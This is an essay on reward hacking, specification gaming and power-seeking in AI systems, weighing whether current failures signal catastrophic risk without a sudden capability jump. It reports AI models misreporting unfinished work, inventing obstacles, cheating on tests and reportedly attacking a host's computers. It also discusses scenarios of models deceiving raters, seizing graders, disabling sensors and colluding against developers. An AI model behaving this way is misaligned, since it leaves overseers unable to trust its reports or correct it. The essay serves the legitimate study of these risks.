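# What reward hacking and power-seeking in current AI systems show about catastrophic risk without a sudden capability jump

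## The dispute and its terms

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. It arises because developers can't directly measure whether a system is helpful or its code is sound, so they train and test it against something they can measure. For years, most known cases came from video games and simulated robots, but recent ones come from commercial products, and some are serious. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers cases up to July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test sets, apparently to cheat on their tests.

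Researchers disagree about what such failures imply for the much larger fear that advanced AI could cause disempowerment, humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. The best-known early arguments for that fear relied on the expectation that one system would suddenly leap far beyond human control. The present failures have come from a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. Some researchers take them as early confirmation that the fear was sound even without the leap. Others see them as the ordinary faults of a young technology, which engineers find and repair while the stakes are still low. Sceptics think that cheating on a test provides very little evidence about catastrophe.

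### Two cases of a proxy going wrong

The standard early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers there trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. A human player understands that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing each pass to hit them again. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

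Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a review from the AI company DeepMind, trace the fault to reward shaping. This is the practice of rewarding an agent for steps along the way because the final goal alone gives it too little to learn from. Shaping is safe when the bonus depends only on how much the agent's position has improved or worsened, because a boat that returns to its starting point then gains nothing overall. The boat instead received a fixed reward for each target, so it could collect more on every lap of the lagoon, and circling became the best available policy.

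Ten years later, a milder, related fault appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, staff found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming. After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, they investigated further and traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", roughly eighty times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style. When staff compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, the reward tended to favour those with them in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

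The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, reinforced by a feedback loop. In its account, the reward favoured outputs that happened to contain the verbal tic, some model outputs were then used for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate chosen examples), and the next model produced the tic more readily. The company retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added a written instruction for that model's use in Codex, its coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and forbade talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other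 animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant.

Both stories involve a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, such as points in place of racing or a style score in place of charm. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming aimed at a reward, test or grader, in training or in use. The boat is a clear example of both. The goblins fit less well, because a playful answer did serve the purpose of the Nerdy personality. The problem was that they appeared too often and spread to other users. They are better described as a *Goodhart effect*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a proxy diverges from the real aim when training optimises the proxy hard.

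Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on what the designers intended. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot arm with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that astonished human experts and proved pivotal. The same kind of search produced both solutions, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones.

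Neither the boat nor the goblins involved anything like a plan. Some recent systems, however, write out their reasoning before they act, and Rogero reproduces passages in which OpenAI models in training reason explicitly about how to make a test pass without doing the work. This makes it possible to ask what the cheating is for, and two answers need to be distinguished. *Score-seeking* is pursuing a high score from whatever grader is in use, regardless of instructions or side effects. *Scheming* is hiding misaligned aims during development in order to pursue them later, where "misaligned" means at odds with what the developers or users intend. A record of caught cheating is weak evidence for or against scheming, because a schemer has reason to behave impeccably on the same test where a score-seeker would cheat, perhaps openly, to raise its score.

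### The older argument and the sudden jump

The classic argument that AI could cause a catastrophe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In their scenario, AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up their own improvement, and one pulls so far ahead that no person, state or rival system can check it. Its final goal might be almost anything, because its builders had no reliable way to give it the one they wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference from people, so the system takes control even without malice.

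In most fields, engineers learn from failures that are small beside the ones they fear, such as a cracked test wing or a valve that sticks in a pilot plant. AI developers couldn't learn this way if there were a *capability discontinuity*, a jump in ability large and sudden enough that earlier systems give little warning of it. The last system before the jump would be too weak to show the fault in a dangerous form, and the first one after it would be too strong for anyone to correct. Developers would then have to get the system's goals right at the first attempt that mattered, with no comparable attempt to learn from. Without the jump, this part of the argument needs a replacement, because people will have lived with the faults of weaker systems for years before they build one that could overpower them.

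*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report by a philosopher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes several meanings of "jump". The rise from a lower level of AI capability to a far riskier one might be fast in calendar time. It might be discontinuous, meaning much faster than past trends would have predicted. It might be concentrated, leaving one actor far ahead of everyone else. AI might drive its own progress in a feedback loop (an "intelligence explosion"), and a single system might do this to itself ("recursive self-improvement"). None of these entails all the others. For example, progress could be very fast and still follow past trends, with several companies at similar levels. In an early debate on the subject, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both expected growth to become much faster but disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localised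 the change would be.

Carlsmith thinks serious risk can arise without any of the five, though speed makes matters worse by giving people less time to learn from failures. An argument is *takeoff-independent* if it holds whether AI progress is sudden or gradual.

### Three premises that need no jump

What remains of the older argument once the jump has gone is a set of three claims, none of which mentions speed.

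*Orthogonality* is the claim that high capability is compatible with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. More intelligence will not make it value winning, or reducing poverty, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "good". The claim concerns what is possible in principle. Bostrom's version allows for strong correlations in practice between the intelligence of the systems people actually build and their goals, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers.

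*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different final goals make the same subgoals useful, such as resources, survival and influence. It is the usual reason for expecting *power-seeking*, which means acting to gain or keep resources, access, influence or freedom from shutdown beyond what the task permits. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's 2012 statement of the thesis: that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goals, and that agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Thorstad, a philosopher and a critic of the argument, points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs a third, stronger claim, which is that agents will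 pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Evidence for the first claim is plentiful and easy to find, but neither that evidence nor mathematical theorems about power-seeking can establish the third claim without further argument.

Goodhart effects make up the remaining premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites work on them in economics, education and healthcare. One of its AI cases is a healthcare screening system, in use in 2019, that did real harm by predicting costs as a proxy for illness. Because unequal access to care meant lower spending on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even where they had more chronic conditions. The harm came from using the wrong proxy and did not involve an agent outwitting anyone. More capable systems add a worry about optimisation,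 because a stronger learner can find high-scoring behaviour that a weaker one would miss, which can widen the gap between the proxy and the aim.

Together, the three claims describe how AI systems could come into conflict with people. Training on proxies gives a reason to expect that some systems will end up with aims that differ slightly or greatly from the intended ones. Orthogonality implies that greater intelligence alone can't be counted on to correct those aims. Instrumental convergence implies that almost any wrong aim, even a silly one, could set a system against people who want to change that aim.

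How much does that establish? Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance and one of the most careful critics of the older argument, accepts both orthogonality and instrumental convergence as people traditionally formulate them. His complaint is that they are not nearly sufficient to show a high level of risk, although many presentations treated them as if they almost were. This seems right. "Almost any goal is possible" says nothing about which goals a given training method tends to produce, and "power is useful" is true of every charity and every shopkeeper. Someone who wants to reach catastrophe from here has to add claims about how hard it is to train the right aims, who would deploy a system with the wrong ones, and why nobody would stop it. (Garfinkel himself doubts the last of these if progress is gradual.)

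### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith supplies those additions and estimates a probability for each. His argument concerns APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world, and those models represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power over humans would achieve. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

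Each percentage below is the probability Carlsmith gave a premise in 2021, assuming the premises above it are true. The last column marks the premises that failures in current systems can test.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Can present failures test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | No; measures of capability bear on it |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | No; commercial and military demand bears on it |
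| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Yes, so far as present systems resemble APS systems |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The power-seeking, yes; the scale, no |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | No |
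| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No; it is largely a question of value |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith calls this figure unstable and reports that low and high probabilities for the premises moved it between about 1% and 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The structure of the argument matters more than the total, because no premise requires a sudden jump in capability, a single dominant system or an AI that rewrites itself. Many competing systems of similar ability would satisfy premise 5 as long as humans ended up without power.

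Present failures test Premise 3 more directly than the other premises. Its easily overlooked last clause requires a faulty system that people still want to use. The boat doesn't meet this requirement, since nobody would want a racing agent that keeps driving in circles and catching fire. The goblin quirk, though trivial, comes closer to meeting it. Users saw the quirk across several model generations, the models were useful enough that the company kept releasing them, and the cause stayed hidden until after the next model's training had begun. The case involves no power-seeking, so it bears on how easily unintended behaviour can reach the public but hardly at all on how dangerous that behaviour might be.

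The evidence for premise 4 has changed within three years. In 2023, Hadshar judged the evidence for specification gaming strong but found no public example of misaligned power-seeking in an AI system, and noted that no specification gaming had yet been catastrophic. AI systems in 2026 have broken into outside computers, which appears to be taking access beyond what a task permits. This doesn't settle whether they sought access as a generally useful resource, as instrumental convergence predicts, or only as the shortest route to a score. The damage is also far below the trillion-dollar threshold, which Carlsmith reckons is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

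Premise 5 cannot be tested directly, for a different reason. People can investigate and report on a failure only if it left them in charge. This would be true whether the world was heading for disempowerment or was never at risk, so survival alone does little to distinguish the two. How quickly people detect failures and whether their repairs hold up in stronger systems provide indirect evidence, but gradual progress in capabilities does not guarantee such evidence. Carlsmith warns that more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts at power people would catch, so visible misbehaviour could become rarer without any change in the systems' underlying aims.

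### What the dispute is about

A *warning shot* is a failure serious enough to alert people to a larger danger but not itself catastrophic. It is evidence that can change what an observer ought to believe about premise 3 or 4. People also respond to it with new tests, new training methods, laws or a halt, which can make the later premises less likely to come true.

The same AI failures can raise one of Carlsmith's probabilities and lower others, as an example with invented changes to his figures shows. If his first two premises are granted, his remaining credences multiply to about 10%. Suppose a run of failures convinces an observer that alignment is hard and raises premise 3 from 40% to 80%. The risk doubles to about 20%. If the same failures prompt repairs that halve premise 4, the risk returns to about 10%. If the repairs also halve premise 5, it falls to about 5%, lower than at the start,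 even though the observer was right to be alarmed.

Carlsmith already expected "a good number of warning shots" before any very costly failure, and his 65% for premise 4 allows for the chance that people respond to them well. On his view, the mere occurrence of a warning shot therefore should not change that estimate much. The estimate should change based on the kind of fault the failure exposes and whether the response removes that fault or only its visible signs. The parties therefore disagree about whether early failures raise the probability of catastrophe by confirming premises or lower it by exposing faults in time.

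## The view that present failures show danger without a sudden jump

The researchers who see present failures as confirming their view made their argument before most of those failures occurred. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano began by rejecting the usual picture of a sudden takeover by one powerful system. He expected AI to spread through the economy over years and thought people could lose control anyway. Later versions of the argument also assume gradual change and add observations of real models.

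### Losing control by degrees

Christiano starts from the claim that trial and error works only on goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whichever ones work. Trial and error can't help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help someone live well. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies for achieving any goal that can be scored.

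In the first of his two scenarios, society hands more decisions to systems that pursue proxies. Law enforcement systems, for example, reduce complaints, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice such problems, choose better proxies and add rules. But as the world grows more complicated, they need AI for that work too, and they have to train the supervising systems on something measurable as well. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They do get richer for a time, and any country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

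In the second scenario, training produces systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because good performance leads people to use and trust it. Christiano does not know how often this would happen. It might be common, because influence is useful for many goals (instrumental convergence) and the intended goal is a narrow target. But training gradually modifies systems that already do roughly the right thing, perhaps from a stage when they are too simple to benefit from a long-term strategy, which could make it less common. If influence-seeking systems did spread, they would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack left society unable to recover from many of them failing together. People would then lose control abruptly, even without a sudden jump in any system's capability.

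*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes how a competent society could reach catastrophe by correcting one failure after another. AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and people judge them by results because they no longer understand the designs. The early failures are crude. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an automated factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones corrupt the communications to hide that they have let the enemy take a city. Engineers respond by penalising systems for frauds discovered later, and by adding satellites, cameras and auditors of the auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as fraud. For years this is close to avoiding fraud altogether, but once machines build and maintain the sensors, systems can commit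 fraud that people will never recognise. In the end machines disable the sensors, replace the training data with permanent good news and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Each system in this story keeps doing what its training rewarded, which is making the world look good to well-informed human judges, and none hides a private agenda. Christiano presents the story as pessimistic. He expected alignment to be easier than in the story, society to cope less well and the outcome to be better. The story also assumes a fairly quick transition. He guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years to go from a slightly strange world to explosive change, and he set the story near the short end. He thought it would be much less frightening at the long end because people would have time to solve the problem, so on his account gradual progress lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

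### Cotra's training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looks more closely at how training could produce a system that tries to take control. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks, with rewards from human ratings and automatic measures. She assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this training is enough to produce a model that can do science by itself, and that Magma takes only basic safety measures. If all three hold, she thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not. In her story, Alex transforms the world very quickly. She chose this for simplicity, although she expected slower progress, and she believes the argument broadly carries over to the slower case.

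Alex is capable enough to understand that it is in training and to predict what its raters will think. The raters are sometimes wrong, and then an honest answer scores worse than the false one they believe. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would earn more reward by concealing that the Earth goes round the Sun. She calls working out what will earn reward and supplying it "playing the training game". Honesty can therefore earn no more reward overall than playing the training game, and it usually earns less.

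Better raters would not remove the incentive to deceive. In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra considers a scheme in which Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on. Alex could behave as if the best-informed judges the company can supply were always watching, and so avoid only the lies those judges could detect.

Cotra's argument owes little to observed failures, as she acknowledged. The models of 2022 didn't understand their own situation well enough to play the training game. She compared researchers studying them to aliens who experiment on mice to learn whether approaching humans will conquer the aliens. She also noted that both sides used the same cases of gaming, one as a warning and the other as proof that such faults are easy to correct. To change her mind, researchers would have to repeatedly train models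 in ways that reward an ability the models have, and correctly predict what particular other thing the models will do instead. That would show that people understand how training departs from maximising reward. But she expected even optimists to find such results very hard to produce. Ordinary observations can hardly count against her argument, so they can't support it much either, and the case for learning from present failures needs more than her essay supplies.

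### What Greenblatt saw in ordinary work

Ryan Greenblatt provides some of what is missing. He is a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to guard against misaligned AI. His essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) is based mostly on his work with Anthropic's AI models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it ran asynchronously (able to do other work while waiting for slow operations) and could be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said that it hadn't. Another time, a model setting up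 new computers ran a script that failed, but the model reported that the job was done.

Opus 4.5 often stopped early on long tasks and cited time limits that didn't exist. Greenblatt added a check that allowed it to finish only after it had written a sentence declaring the whole checklist complete, and it sometimes wrote the sentence when the checklist wasn't complete. Opus 4.6 left fewer jobs badly unfinished but cheated more, possibly because he was giving it harder work. On some kinds of very hard task without a clean automatic test, it cheated well over half the time. Once, he had several runs compete to raise a score and asked a model to merge their methods. One method had scored well by cheating blatantly. The merging model identified the cheating as soon as he asked about it but hadn't flagged it before then, and he had already wasted time on the merged version.

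This is one expert's experience, without controlled measurements, and Greenblatt deliberately works near the limits of what the models can do. He often can't tell misalignment from lack of ability. The models' readiness to admit faults when asked makes incompetence a less complete explanation, since they could recognise problems they had left out of their reports. However, a direct question may have prompted a check that the model hadn't made before. The evidence shows that such behaviour occurs in demanding professional use, but not how common it is elsewhere.

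Greenblatt calls the pattern *apparent-success-seeking* because the model tries to appear to have done well, sometimes at the expense of actually doing well. He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that performed well in training, combined with something like motivated reasoning. He does not think it reflects coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. He has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and clearly intentional way, although the false declarations about the checklist come close. He still believes this kind of misalignment would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

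### From a high score to control of the grader

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026), by Greenblatt's colleague Alex Mallen, gives the fullest account of how a tendency to oversell could lead to a loss of human control. Mallen uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on performing well in training and tests. The family includes score-seeking and wanting to be the model that the company deploys. The second of these comes closest to scheming. Together, Cotra's essay and the two Redwood essays describe a path to loss of control whose early stages are visible now, though the later stages are predictions.

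The path begins with imperfect grading, because long, open-ended tasks are hard to grade and a polished report can hide a gap in the work. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would have been obvious, and for not mentioning the omission. He infers this from the models' behaviour and did not observe the training. The general mechanism is better documented in the case of OpenAI's goblins.

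The habit then spreads beyond the tasks in which models learned it. Greenblatt saw this directly in his own projects, though how far it spreads is unclear. In his experience, the models' tendency to try to look successful did not lead to arbitrarily extreme behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that some models will take much more extreme actions to get a good score.

Next, developers judge success over longer periods. Greenblatt and Mallen both expect companies to start training models on real projects, partly to reduce the sloppiness that makes them less useful. A model's score could then depend on whether anyone discovers a shortcut weeks later, which would give the model a reason to care about what happens in those weeks. Christiano's engineers similarly lengthened the period when they penalised frauds discovered late. Mallen adds that developers might score each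 action by its estimated contribution to the success of a whole deployment. The model might then treat the deployment as one long task, and its many copies would have a reason to work together. Companies have a clear commercial motive for such training, but how it would affect what models pursue is a prediction.

A model that wants a high score over a long period has reason to take control of the grading. Cotra considers several things that Alex, her hypothetical model, might want. If Alex cares about a number stored in a data centre, it could seize the data centre and edit the number. If the number has to come from particular people, it could coerce them. If it wants people to believe it is doing well, it could control everything they see. Cotra's *Appendices* include smaller steps in the same direction, such as altering the rating website so that a "thumbs down" registers as a "thumbs up".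 Current models already exploit weak graders, for instance by writing code that returns the expected answers to specific tests. Lasting control over the process that produces the reward is a much larger step, so this part of the argument relies on extrapolation.

People can repair a grader or switch it off, so a system that aims to keep control of its score must also be able to stop them. Takeover would then be an instance of instrumental convergence, arising from even a goal as narrow as a high score. Cotra expects the attempt to become worthwhile once its chance of success is high enough. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation earns a system 90 points out of 100 on average, a successful takeover earns 100 and a failed one earns nothing. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the developers guarantee 99 points for cooperation, the chance must be above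 99%. Mallen proposes something like this guarantee, in which developers give such systems most of what they seek as long as they appear to cooperate. He doubts that it would work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable system might conclude that force is more reliable than any human promise. The guarantee also conflicts with training, which needs to give lower rewards for worse work.

Mallen shares some of the doubt that a system seeking reward only on its current task would take over the world. If the task consists of a few actions, the system could do little to seize power before the task ended. The prediction of takeover therefore depends heavily on the earlier prediction that training will lengthen the period a model cares about. Developers have some influence over that period. Mallen suggests dividing ambitious projects into small assignments so that no single system has a task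 large enough to make subversion worthwhile, though this would make coordination harder.

### Handing over safety research

The same fault could contribute to a catastrophe even if no score-seeking system ever tried to seize anything. Greenblatt says the best current plan for managing AI risk relies on AI systems to do much of the safety research, and eventually nearly all of it. The hope is that each generation of these systems will make the next one safer. This requires them to do good work on questions that are confusing and hard to check, which is where he finds the fault is worst today.

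Models that do well only where someone can check the result would speed up capability research more than safety research. Capability researchers can run an experiment and see whether performance on a test improves, but there is no comparable test for whether a safety method will still work on a system more capable than its supervisors. These models would also produce convincing safety reports, so the people in charge might not realise how far safety research had fallen behind. Mallen calls this Potemkin work, after the sham villages with showy fronts. He considers it perhaps the biggest drawback of fitness-seeking, and the main risk from it in the near term.

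Greenblatt calls a world dominated by this problem "Slopolis". Its AI systems are highly capable but produce poor work that looks good wherever experts cannot easily settle what is right. At the start of 2025, he instead expected blatant cheating that people could often detect afterwards but would struggle to eliminate. He now thinks Slopolis is more likely around the time AI fully automates AI research. He expects the specific faults he saw to lessen greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but to persist on the work that is hardest to check.

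Greenblatt tried having a second AI review the work. With instructions he had tailored to each problem, this resolved about 80% of one fault and 50% of another. Without such tailoring, the results would have been worse. Reviewers often accepted the misleading reports, and occasionally missed a cheat even when he had told them to look for that exact kind. Their ratings were also sometimes a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Outside reviewers seemed less able to judge projects accurately when those projects had included regular reviews of their own. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that optimising the work to pass one kind of review also made it better at passing others.

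This route stays closer to the evidence than a direct takeover does, because it requires only that the behaviour Greenblatt has already seen continues and that people decide to rely on the systems that show it. It also weakens one reason for comfort about Christiano's 2021 story, which is that the story left out the safety work AI assistants would be doing as the economy changed. But poor safety research disempowers people only if a dangerous system comes after it, so this route still needs a separate argument for that danger.

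It also depends on how fast AI progresses. Greenblatt expects AI research to accelerate so sharply once AI automates it that people would have little choice but to hand over the work quickly. Earlier systems would have shown the fault for years, so this acceleration would not be a capability discontinuity, but it would leave much less time to fix the fault than Christiano's longer timescales would. Mallen grants that if progress were slow enough for people to do the safety research themselves, sloppy AI work could even help by delaying more powerful systems.

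### Short-sighted and easily caught

Mallen accepts much of the objection that a system that pursues the nearest score seems unlikely to overthrow anyone. He calls fitness-seekers notably safer than "classic schemers", which pursue a single long-term goal that requires control of the world's resources. Many fitness-seekers want something that people could easily give them. Each copy also cares about its own score and would report another copy if the report earned a reward, which makes copies more useful as monitors of one another. Above all, fitness-seekers have to act during the current task, so developers will probably see them misbehave before they are powerful enough to be dangerous.

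Mallen replies that these advantages may not last, because a short-sighted aim gives a system little guidance when the situation changes. If a system that wants reward finds clear evidence that nobody is training it any more and no reward exists, its behavior becomes hard to predict, and it might adopt a more ambitious aim. A copy that adopted a long-term goal would have a reason to spread it to other copies through shared files or messages, while copies that care only about their current score would have little reason to resist or to spread their own outlook. Mallen cites a milder precedent, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X, which he attributes to a chance trait that spread from one output to the next. He thinks this kind of drift is currently the most plausible way for a company to suffer a catastrophic loss of control over AI systems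 running inside it, though he considers all such ways implausible for now.

A system that is easy to satisfy can also be bribed by anyone who can offer it a reward. An ambitious copy of the system could promise the other copies high scores in return for their help. The promise would be credible if a takeover looked likely to succeed, since the winners would need almost no resources to hand out scores. Selfish systems could then cooperate against their developers without sharing a goal.

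Mallen presents all this as speculation. He adds that by the time an AI is capable of taking over, it may no longer be a fitness-seeker, because competition between motives, or the system's reflection on its aims, may favour longer-term goals. This weakens the prediction that a score-seeker will seize power, but it offers little reassurance about score-seeking, because the system that replaced the score-seeker could well be worse.

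These systems are most useful to developers because they are visible, and developers could use the evidence to justify a pause or more expensive safety methods. Mallen fears that developers will instead grow used to gradually worsening behaviour, or train away whatever they catch. Cotra had described the second danger in her story of Alex. If Magma punishes a failed attempt to seize control, Alex learns to avoid attempts that people can discover in time to punish. A successful attempt would still earn the most reward, because nobody could then take the reward away.

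## The view that failures seen early can be corrected

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel questioned the older argument's "brain in a box" scenario, a version of the sudden jump in which AI stays narrow and fairly weak until one laboratory produces a system with broad, human-like intelligence. He thought it more likely that many systems would improve gradually. If so, mild versions of a safety fault should appear before extreme ones, and institutions should have time to respond. For example, if a certain way of training AI made it deceptive, the first deceptive systems would be clumsy, and their lies would lose a company money or embarrass it. Developers could then change the training before anyone built a system that lied well.

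Garfinkel also objected to how the older argument often reasoned about goals, which was that most possible goals would be dangerous in a powerful system, so a real system would probably have a dangerous one. He compared this to the windows of an aeroplane. If a plane had 100 windows, each either open or shut, only one arrangement in about 10³⁰ would have them all shut. Passengers still don't expect to find one open in flight, because nobody chooses the arrangement at random. Design, testing and regulation all favour keeping the windows shut. Similarly, we can infer little about AI from the number of dangerous goals unless we know how developers and training select among possible goals.

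This analogy defeats the inference from "most goals are dangerous", but it doesn't show that training selects safe ones. Engineers can't see a model's goals the way they can see an open window, so they select for behaviour that looks good to them, and Cotra's hypothetical model Alex would easily pass that kind of selection. The analogy therefore works best for faults that show up in testing.

Garfinkel's interview came out in July 2020, but he says in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he recorded it about a year earlier. So his argument predates ChatGPT and nearly all the failures now in dispute.

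### Shah's case for correction by default

Rohin Shah made a similar case in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. He meant this to hold even if longtermists, who were then the people most concerned about AI because of its effects on the far future, did no further work. Bergal (2019) called the figure unusually large in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, and Shah said it felt overconfident.

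His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, even if the progress might be fast. An AI twice as capable as a human would lead to one three times as capable and then four, without a jump from two to ten thousand. AI systems would then probably first fail in ways that did not cause extinction, and researchers would learn from those failures. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more, though he trusted this number even less than his other estimate.

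Shah thought that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, because people who understood what a hostile system was doing would switch it off. He would be very surprised if nobody had first caught an AI deceiving people in a less harmful case. He argued that developers would notice when a system withheld important information and would investigate why. His interviewers suggested that developers might mistake deception for an ordinary error in unfamiliar conditions. Shah doubted this but admitted that he had no particular argument against it. This confusion has since become a practical problem. Greenblatt often can't tell whether a Claude model that oversells its work is misaligned or just not capable enough.

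Shah also had weaker reasons for optimism. Training seemed to him to produce a mishmash of habits that had tended to earn reward, and he doubted that a system built from such habits would pursue power as single-mindedly as the older argument assumed. People, after all, pursue money and influence only up to a point, and others can persuade them to change their goals. Shah said this lowered his confidence in the arguments for danger but was not an argument for safety. He also guessed that more capable systems would be easier to understand, because they would rely on concepts people use, such as cause, object and deception. Researchers might find a part of a network that responds when one person in a conversation is deceiving another.

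Shah's estimate left out one kind of catastrophe that he thought entirely possible. AI systems might gradually come to run the whole economy until people had little say in it. This resembles Christiano's first scenario, and catching deception early would not prevent it, because it could happen without any system deceiving anyone.

### Releasing systems in order to learn

AI companies use the same reasoning to explain why they release their systems in stages, a policy called *iterative deployment*. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that developers learn best from repeated releases and corrections. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) While a system is still too weak to cause a disaster, its users try things that no test designer thought of. If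 a company kept its work secret until it had a very powerful system, the public would experience a jump in capability even if progress inside the company had been gradual.

Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He is the first author of the company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which his co-author Samuel Albanie discussed in AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). The paper assumes that capability will not jump without a matching increase in computing power and research effort. If that holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models before they need them for the next.

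Iterative deployment only exposes faults that appear after release. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so the warning came from testing rather than release. Companies that release models gradually also need to be gradual in expanding what they let unreleased models do, because a company's most capable system is usually one it hasn't released.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from the companies that build AI to the organisations that use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change and cautious where mistakes are costly. In their view, a system must do minor tasks well before anyone trusts it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible.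 If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat deception by AI as an important engineering problem and recommend controls that don't depend on a system's goals, such as monitoring and strict limits on what it can access. Later that year, they published a guide to the essay, explaining that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable.

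Unlike Garfinkel's and Shah's arguments, theirs doesn't rely on developers alone. Even if a company releases a faulty model, thousands of hospitals, banks and public bodies still have to decide how much to trust it. But this safeguard depends on how cautious those organizations are, and companies already let AI agents run code on their own computers. An omission in a polished report is also much harder to spot than a robot taking instructions too literally.

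### Five conditions for correction

All these versions of the argument rely on the same five conditions:

1. The fault appears while the stakes are low.
2. Someone notices it and recognises what it is.
3. Someone able to fix it has a motive to do so.
4. The fix still works in stronger systems.
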